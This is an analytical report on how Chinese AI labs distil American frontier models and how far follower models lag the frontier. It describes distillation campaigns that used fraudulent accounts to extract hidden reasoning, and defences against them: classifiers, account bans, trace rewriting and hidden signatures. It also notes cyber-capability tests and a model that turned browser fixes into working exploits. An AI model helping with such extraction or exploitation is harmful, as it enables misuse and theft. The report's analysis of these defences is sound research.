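AI companies pay specialist firms for experts' worked solutions and judgements. AI Proem reports hearing the same story about these sales several times, always off the record. In one example, a leading lab pays around $10 million for a dataset that the vendor agrees not to sell to anyone else for one or two months. Afterwards, companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax allegedly buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. Some first distil the model trained on the data, then buy a narrower selection to fill the gaps. They aim for 80% to 90% of the ability at a fifth to a tenth of the cost.

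That resembles the one-tenth figure from the Beijing meeting, but it refers to money rather than compute, and to a somewhat weaker model. If the story is true, it also explains part of the lag, because the follower has to wait for the exclusive period to end and then negotiate, train and test.

Nobody has publicly documented the prices or contracts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lends the general idea some support, finding that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train. CNAS adds that China's expert-data industry is less developed, which gives Chinese companies a reason to buy abroad or to distil.

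### How much Chinese companies depend on distillation

American companies had suspected Chinese rivals of distillation for some time. Around the time of R1's release, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic concluded that these companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

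Lambert estimated that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. MiniMax and Moonshot collected nearly all of them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, so he thought this much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. He still didn't consider it a crucial factor, because it's hard to fit a teacher model's answers into a training recipe, and some teachers unexpectedly make the student model worse.

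Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek to be negligible, but the numbers alone don't prove that. On his assumption, 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, and DeepSeek had used about 4 billion to turn Qwen into a reasoning model. Some of the exchanges were probably less useful for teaching reasoning, though, because DeepSeek used them to grade answers or to produce replies that would pass Chinese censorship.

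CNAS, by contrast, overstates the amount when it argues that even a third of the tokens would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by "orders of magnitude". It puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens, and a third of Lambert's total is 8 to 21 times as much, or roughly one order of magnitude. An equal three-way split also makes little sense, because DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges.

Later disclosures involved many more exchanges. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, it accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and a single Alibaba operation accounted for 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). If those 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they contained between 1.5 trillion and 3.8 trillion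 tokens, or 10% to 25% as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Lambert made his estimate before these figures came out, and they strengthen the case for a large effect.

That same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation. Their joint advisory described distillation as the core of the development strategy of six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. However, the amount of data the companies collected doesn't show how much it improved their models.

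Some details in the agencies' advisory are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies also write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. In August, Lambert had judged that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. Both can be right only if Moonshot gained little from that data.

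*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, another Washington think tank, compiles the accusations and draws more cautious conclusions from them. SCSP notes that the counts come from the accusing companies and that nobody has independently verified them. It also cautions that a shrinking gap on benchmarks doesn't prove distillation caused it, since Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own. On SCSP's approximate figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, but had grown to 9 by November 2025. According to the agencies, Chinese companies were distilling heavily while the gap grew.

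### The case that reinforcement learning matters more

Beren Millidge, a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, thinks people have exaggerated the effect of distillation. In his view, the teacher's answers mainly provide a "cold start" that gets the student to the point where it sometimes solves a problem, and reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. A follower still has to do the difficult parts itself, which are building varied practice tasks, preventing the model from cheating on them and scoring answers reliably.

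Millidge adds that a follower can do without the cold start. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 from the base model using only reinforcement learning. This worked, though it was less efficient and gave somewhat odd results. A developer can also have its own model attempt each problem many times, then fine-tune it on the correct answers.

How much compute that alternative takes depends on how often the student succeeds. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters solves one problem in a hundred, and its developer wants a million correct answers of 5,000 tokens each. The model has to write 100 million answers. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of the compute for the base model's pre-training. If the model solves only one problem in 10,000, it takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as the pre-training. Using a teacher that solves most of the problems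 would avoid nearly all of that compute.

So distillation should help most with tasks that are still far beyond the student. Lambert makes a similar point about new domains and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. For skills the student already has to some degree, losing access to the teacher would be a modest setback.

Experiments by the American companies suggest that good answers from a teacher add more than Millidge implies. Anthropic trained some students on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and others on summaries of it. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the first group solved 80.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and the second 71.8%. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*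 that students that saw the exact reasoning still did better after a small amount of reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning might have closed the gap. Both experiments compare one form of distillation with another, so we would also need the score of a student that had no teacher to find out what distillation adds in total.

CNAS argues that Chinese companies compete fiercely, so putting so much effort into distillation would be a remarkable mistake if it didn't benefit them. This is persuasive, but it shows only that the benefit exceeds the price, and access to a teacher is cheap compared with chips. A model the size of V3 could write 400 billion tokens with about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, 1% of what V3's pre-training took. The answers are worth more than that compute because another developer has already trained the teacher.

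CNAS accepts that nobody can yet measure the effect of distillation properly. Doing so would take two training runs that differ only in whether they include the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but that could be because software skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about useful work.

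The two sides are partly answering different questions. Millidge asks whether Chinese progress would stop without American teacher models, and he is probably right that it would not. That doesn't settle how much more compute the same models would have taken. For companies that can't buy enough chips, even cutting compute by a factor of two or three matters a great deal. Lambert points out that paying for a teacher model's answers is one of the few ways such a company can turn money into more compute. In a September podcast, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), he and Denain, of Epoch AI, debated whether distillation explains the gap.

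The effect may also be shrinking. In August, Lambert argued that reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final ability than it used to, so fine-tuning on a teacher's answers contributes less. Developers of open models have also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher and that a smaller one may work better.

### Borrowing in both directions

American companies distil each other's models too. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, by the lawyer and researcher Sokhansanj (2026), Elon Musk acknowledged under oath that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another. Millidge describes Western companies as distilling people, because they pay experts to write out their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts for the same purpose, but models are cheaper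 and easier to manage.

Western firms also take Chinese open-weight models and train them further, which the licences allow. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital finds it odd that American developers can lawfully build on Chinese models that may contain abilities taken from American ones, but can't learn from the American models directly.

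It's hard to trace which developers have trained on data from other developers' models. Some analysts have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and inferred that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of data. Epoch AI is unsure how strong this evidence is, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic has trained on data from DeepSeek.

### What companies have done about it

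Pioneers first tried to hide their models' reasoning, the most useful material for distillers. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of it since o1, and Google later hid Gemini's as well. But distillers kept trying to recover it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort that began in July 2026 to extract hidden reasoning, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

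OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their defences in the autumn. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who can try thousands of times will still succeed occasionally, so OpenAI also looks for groups of accounts that work together. It bans thousands of accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

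In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise and block attempts to extract reasoning, and resumed charging for blocked requests. It also stopped new accounts from editing the conversation around a piece of reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2, this rule applies to every account that uses the API.

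Even a cut of that size may leave distillers with plenty of data. If Anthropic had blocked 90% to 99% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have got through. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to train R1's students. But what gets through may be less useful if it consists of summaries. In Anthropic's experiment, the students that learned from summaries did clearly but not disastrously worse, failing 28.2% of the problems instead of 19.6%.

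Developers could also make a model's output less useful for distillation. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrite a model's reasoning so that the answer stays correct but a student model learns less from the text. They also embed a hidden signature that shows up in any model trained on the text, which could provide the kind of proof that the public accusations lack. The American agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive.

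These defences have drawbacks. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and some developers had to rewrite their software. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to read it, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Distillers can also move to a company with weaker defences, so Anthropic wants its competitors to adopt similar ones. A pioneer could go further and withhold its best models, but it would then lose the sales from them.

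### What governments have done

The American government has mostly issued warnings. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 described foreign distillation campaigns as deliberate and industrial in scale, and promised to help companies defend themselves. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify and punish those responsible. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

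A second bill, from members of both parties, would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The government could also put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them, but it had not done so over distillation by mid-October (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

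Existing law offers AI companies limited help against distillation. Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not legally theft. Copyright doesn't protect model-written text without enough human authorship, the student model doesn't copy a patented design, and answers available to any customer are hardly trade secrets. He sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, when people use false identities to regain access after a company has blocked them.

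Sokhansanj acknowledged in July that the case for a trade secret would be stronger if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. OpenAI's account of the campaign against its models, published in September, weakens that part of his argument.

He also thinks policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it, and suggests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate. CNAS replies that the evidence is already strong enough to act on, and that each new generation of American models gives Chinese companies abilities they will keep. Once one of them has copied an ability into its own model and published the weights, others can learn from that model without access to an American one.

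## How far behind followers run, and whether they can overtake

Outsiders seldom know how much compute a follower has used, but anyone can look up a model's release date and test scores. Most of the evidence about followers is therefore about their lag. In 2026, published estimates of the lag for leading Chinese models ranged from about five weeks to eight months. These estimates cover different models and also define lag differently, so a single model can have several lags.

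### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag can be backward-looking, meaning the time since the pioneers reached the follower's current level, or forward-looking, meaning the time the follower will need to reach the pioneers' current level. Most published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure is a forecast.

Even measuring a past lag takes some judgement, because models come out at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared ways to measure it for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 155.5, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag is 5.3 months if counted from the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the lower-scoring of the two, and 4.4 months if counted from the release of GPT-5.4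 Pro. A third option is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines in months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. It takes scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time.

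| Scale | Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Next model above or below | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Next model above | 3.1 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Next model above or below | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Fitted trends | 6.1 months |
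| Epoch Capabilities Index | Forward-looking, from fitted trends | 11 months |

The last row is a forecast of when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not offer to the general public. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161 and expects the Chinese trend to reach it in March 2027, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months after the announcement.

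The choice of index matters more here than the choice of method. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Chinese models do well on both. The Epoch index covers a broader set of skills and uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult each test is, rather than having an editor set the weights. scaling01 considers the Intelligence Index a good guide to everyday usefulness and the Epoch index a better guide to general ability.

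A backward-looking lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, whatever the pioneer does. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index against Kimi's 337. That release widened the gap in ability but didn't affect the lag.

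### What the measurements show

Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, American developers built every model at the frontier, and Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months. Other estimates cover open-weight models, and most of the best of these are Chinese. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's findings on them. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have made their own measurements.

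| Follower | What the test covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models | Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models | Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests in five fields | April 2026 | about 8 months |
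| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's cybersecurity tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

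Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about three months further behind than the best Chinese one. Its developer has no trouble buying chips, so a long lag isn't always due to a shortage of compute.

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in cybersecurity was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's newer range, but it comes from different tests. On Raschka's scale, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

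Measuring a lag in months can also make the gap look smaller than it is. In early 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models four months, or 8 points, behind on its index. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, an open-weight developer would need almost seven months to gain those 8 points and reach the level of early 2026's closed models.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against measuring one continuous lag, because each benchmark suits the models of its time and reveals little once most models do well on it. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and test each era's models on that era's benchmarks. In each era, a closed developer jumped ahead and others then worked out how it had done so. With each new era, open models took half as long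 as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the result depends on which models count as the first of their era. It measures how long followers take to match that first model, and this time can shrink from era to era while followers stay equally far behind the frontier. R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests 4.3 months after o1-preview came out, but by then OpenAI had released the full o1 and announced o3.

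### What Kimi K3 showed

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who thought K3 had disproved the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. Moonshot was more modest and said that, overall, K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a week earlier.

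Axios relied on Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. K3 came first there in front-end coding, or building the visible part of websites. Other tests gave very different results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American result |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, by human votes | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 |
| Office work, on private tasks | 1,543 | 1,574 |
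| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | about 39% | close to 90% |
| Software flaws exploited to take full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |

The mathematics result comes from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American figures in those rows are averages for the models best at cyberattacks, tested with their safeguards off. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

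In Moonshot's own announcement, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics.

thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and probably six, and noted that its preliminary score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He also quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind, with post-training closer. K3 was a strong model that arrived about when the trend predicted, a week after one American release and before the next ones. Commentators compared it with the frontier at a moment when a follower looks its best.

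### Private tests and real work

Followers trail by less on public tests than on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run a machine-learning test called WeirdML, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score, which gives about 110 lags. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

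This is probably because open-model developers train towards the public tests, deliberately or not. But other factors may exaggerate the difference. Testers often run open models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and some providers serve the models badly. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private test, FrontierMath. All three benchmarks of abstract reasoning in the sample are private, so part of the difference may come from open models being weaker at reasoning.

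CAISI (2026) found a similar pattern for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models about two months old. On a suite that CAISI had fixed in advance, which includes two non-public tests, V4 was roughly as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

V4 scored within six percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests and on a set of science questions. The gaps were far wider on newer or hidden tests. V4 solved 44% of a private set of programming tasks, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and 46% of a set of abstract puzzles, against 79%. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 had about 13 times V4's odds of solving a given task, so it would solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 solved it half the time. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the outcome, but the WeirdML team independently reached much the same result.

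Kimi K3 is an exception. It came second, behind Fable 5, on the office-work test in the table above, which uses fully private tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), though, the model took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

The WeirdML team suspect that the gap in real work is larger still, because even private benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score, and closed developers learn more from business customers. They call this speculation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) is more positive about the Z.ai model of that name, released in August. Lambert considers its scores genuine but thinks the model is probably narrower than its American rivals. It can't handle images, for instance, and Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses.

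A model that is behind can still be useful or dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on unpatched versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

A second hidden gap lies between released and unreleased models. Lambert thinks Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a pioneer holds a model back for two months and a follower releases at once, a public lag of three months means the follower was five months behind in development. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not in its final form. Fable 5, a model of similar ability, was released to the public on 9 June. Counting from February would add three and a half months to any lag measured against Fable 5.

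### What a short lag proves about compute

A follower can be close behind the leader because catching up takes little compute, or because it has bought a lot of compute. To tell which, we need to know how much compute each used for models of equal ability.

Epoch AI's data contain one good match between a leader and a follower. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 141.6. DeepSeek's updated R1, from May 2025, took 4.0 × 10^24 and scored 141.8. DeepSeek's final training run therefore used about an eighth as much compute, close to the tenth from Beijing. The three-month delay explains a factor of 1.3 if compute requirements fall threefold a year, and 2 if they fall 16-fold. The remaining factor of four to six is left to distillation, better engineering and narrower aims.

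Other pairs show how much the apparent saving depends on which model is treated as the pioneer. xAI's Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and scored 138.7. The original R1 scored slightly higher with about a ninetieth of the compute, but it came out four weeks before Grok 3, so it can't have saved compute by following Grok 3. Pioneers also train models on small compute budgets. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored 139.6 with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

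The evidence is much poorer for the newest followers. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* reports that Moonshot has not disclosed which chips or how many training tokens it used for Kimi K3. The article's guess is that Moonshot had thousands of Nvidia Hopper chips. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, which is only a plausible range, pre-training took between 9 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is two to four and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from eight months earlier. Moonshot also says it made training about 2.5 times as efficient. On these figures, K3 owed its strength to more compute as well as better methods, so it is a poor example of catching up with little compute.

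We can also ask what lag to expect from a compute disadvantage alone. On the benchmark estimates used earlier, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would trail by about eight and a half months. A lag of L months then corresponds to a compute disadvantage of

10^(L/8.5)

A follower three months behind the leader performs as if it had 2.3 times less compute, and one eight months behind as if it had 8.7 times less. If the follower actually has ten times less compute, a three-month lag means that it gets help equivalent to about 4.4 times more compute, for example from distillation. An eight-month lag means that it gets almost no such help.

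The public and private tests therefore also imply different estimates of how much compute followers save. The public tests suggest that followers have found a way to make up for much of their shortage of compute, while the private tests suggest that they are about where their compute would put them. The figure of eight and a half months is rough, because the estimates behind it have wide error margins and followers' true disadvantage may be larger or smaller than tenfold.

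A short lag is also a poor guide to how many people a follower can serve. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it had run short of computing capacity.

### Leading with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match the frontier after a few months, or even get ahead of it. The tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

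Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers three ways followers can make up the difference: finding better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps followers more than leaders. Only the first can put a follower in front, because the other two depend on what a leader has already done.

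Poorer developers may come up with better methods, because they have to be efficient and so may try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute. A company planning a training run many times larger loses many times more if a risky idea fails, so it may prefer a proven recipe. DeepSeek, for example, invented both GRPO and a way to reduce the memory its models need.

Ho still expects the richer companies to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments, pay more for researchers and gain more from methods that work best at large scale. The record supports this, since OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the laws relating compute to performance, and reasoning models.

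Copying takes time even when knowledge spreads instantly. A follower that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. A leader improving by 14 points a year would gain another 3.5 in that time.

Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute "probably can't" fully make up for the shortfall, even with distillation. He doesn't rule out a follower overtaking the leaders, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models, and he stresses that the evidence is limited.

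The verdict applies to developers with little compute, whether or not they are Chinese. Ho thinks China's compute disadvantage is unlikely to shrink much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips at home. He is unsure what will happen after that. If Chinese companies had as much compute as American ones, their skill at copying could help them overtake, because a follower that has caught up using less compute needs only one good idea of its own to get ahead.

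Trend lines don't settle the question either. In July, scaling01 extended the trends for American and Chinese models and found that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the Epoch index. The Artificial Analysis index has a maximum score of 100, which slows the leader's gains on it. Moonshot and Z.ai still improved faster after a correction for this, so the cap isn't the whole explanation. But much of their progress was on tested skills that developers can practise, so it may not continue on harder ones.

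### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

Ho assumes that a tenfold gap in compute will always matter. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that it will matter less and less. Each further increase in compute improves a model's predictions less than the last, so developers with small budgets should eventually have models that perform nearly as well as those of the richest.

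Their argument starts from the usual relationship between training compute C and prediction error L:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. One developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while another starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year), so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second.

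The big spender's lead grows at first, and the difference in error peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the big spender's budget is more than 300,000 times larger, but by the same formula the difference has fallen to about 0.09. After 20 years it is about 0.01, because both models are close to the limit of 1.7. The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With the value from the older Kaplan scaling laws, the peak comes after about ten years.

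In this model, the poorer developer converges on the richer one but never overtakes it. Convergence also depends on whether small differences in prediction error matter, and the Epoch index suggests that they do. Multiplying compute by ten adds about the same number of points at every level of the index, so a developer that always has a tenth of the compute stays about the same number of points behind. Measured by prediction error, that developer's gap shrinks every year. Both scales describe the same models, so we have to decide which is closer to what people care about.

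The arithmetic of long tasks supports Epoch's view. An AI model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes only 13%. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their own model, where a big spender's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row.

They also say where the argument may fail. It assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data let models learn things that no human text contains, so there may be no fixed limit for everyone to approach. Even a small advantage can decide who wins in contests such as hacking and defence. Their evidence from real models is also mixed. Models within a fixed price range have come closer to the best ones, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best was constant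 or growing. Frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the argument applies best to training on human text, which matters less than it used to.

### AI that does AI research

The leaders' advantage could also grow. As models get better at AI research, the companies with the best models and the most chips can use more of them as researchers. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gains from this were noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to become decisive within a few years. The gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

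A follower may be able to use the leader's own models to compete with it. Suppose a company trains a model that helps it build a better one, which helps it build a third, and then sells access to the third. A follower can use that model in its own research and build the fourth, without having paid for the first two. Automated research would then weaken the lead, because the follower could skip most of the steps the leader took.

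For this to work, the leader has to sell its best research model. It could instead keep that model for its own staff and sell a weaker or more specialised one, or limit how much any customer can use. Even if it does sell the model, it has had the use of it for longer. Say it uses a new model internally for h months before release and needs p months to build the next one. A follower that starts on release day, and needs f months, gets there first only if

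f < p − h

If the leader needs six months and holds the model back for three, the follower has to do the same work in under three months to overtake. It would also have fewer chips for running AI researchers and for training. Because it gets only the model's answers, not its weights, it has to start from its own base model. The follower's chances are much better if the leader releases immediately, or if someone steals the weights.

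Followers can also automate research with their own models, for example by having them write better kernels, the small programs that control how a chip does its calculations. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of this skill, and that good kernels reduce the compute that every experiment needs. Interconnects suggests that if models improve partly by learning from their users, a company that releases a model within days will start learning sooner than one that tests for months.

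Public models do not yet show the leaders pulling away. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, the shortest of the five lags Raschka lists for major open-weight models since 2024. But if automated research is already widening the gap, the effect would appear first in unreleased models, which none of these measurements include.

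## How cheap following changes when pioneers release

A pioneer can charge high prices only while nobody else sells an equally good model. It has to recover the cost of its research compute in that time, so even a successful model can lose money if followers catch up quickly. Whether the threat of a follower makes the pioneer release sooner depends on what the follower needs to catch up.

### What a few months of exclusivity are worth

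*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates, for example, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Over the next four months, until GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on compute to serve users. That left about $2 billion, or about $500 million a month. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months.

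Suppose a pioneer spends $5 billion on a model and earns a margin of $500 million a month until a follower arrives. It needs ten months to break even. If the follower arrives after 12 months, the pioneer has earned $1 billion more than the model cost, but if the follower arrives after three, the pioneer is $3.5 billion short.

The margin probably won't drop to zero the day a follower arrives. The last row of the table shows the case where it falls to $200 million a month for the rest of the year, after which the pioneer replaces the model.

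| | 12 months of exclusivity | 3 months of exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Margin earned before the follower arrives | $6.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Result if the margin then disappears | $1.0 billion profit | $3.5 billion loss |
| Result if the margin then falls to $200 million a month | $1.0 billion profit | $1.7 billion loss |

With three months of exclusivity, the pioneer would break even only if it earned $389 million a month, or 78% of its original margin, over the other nine months.

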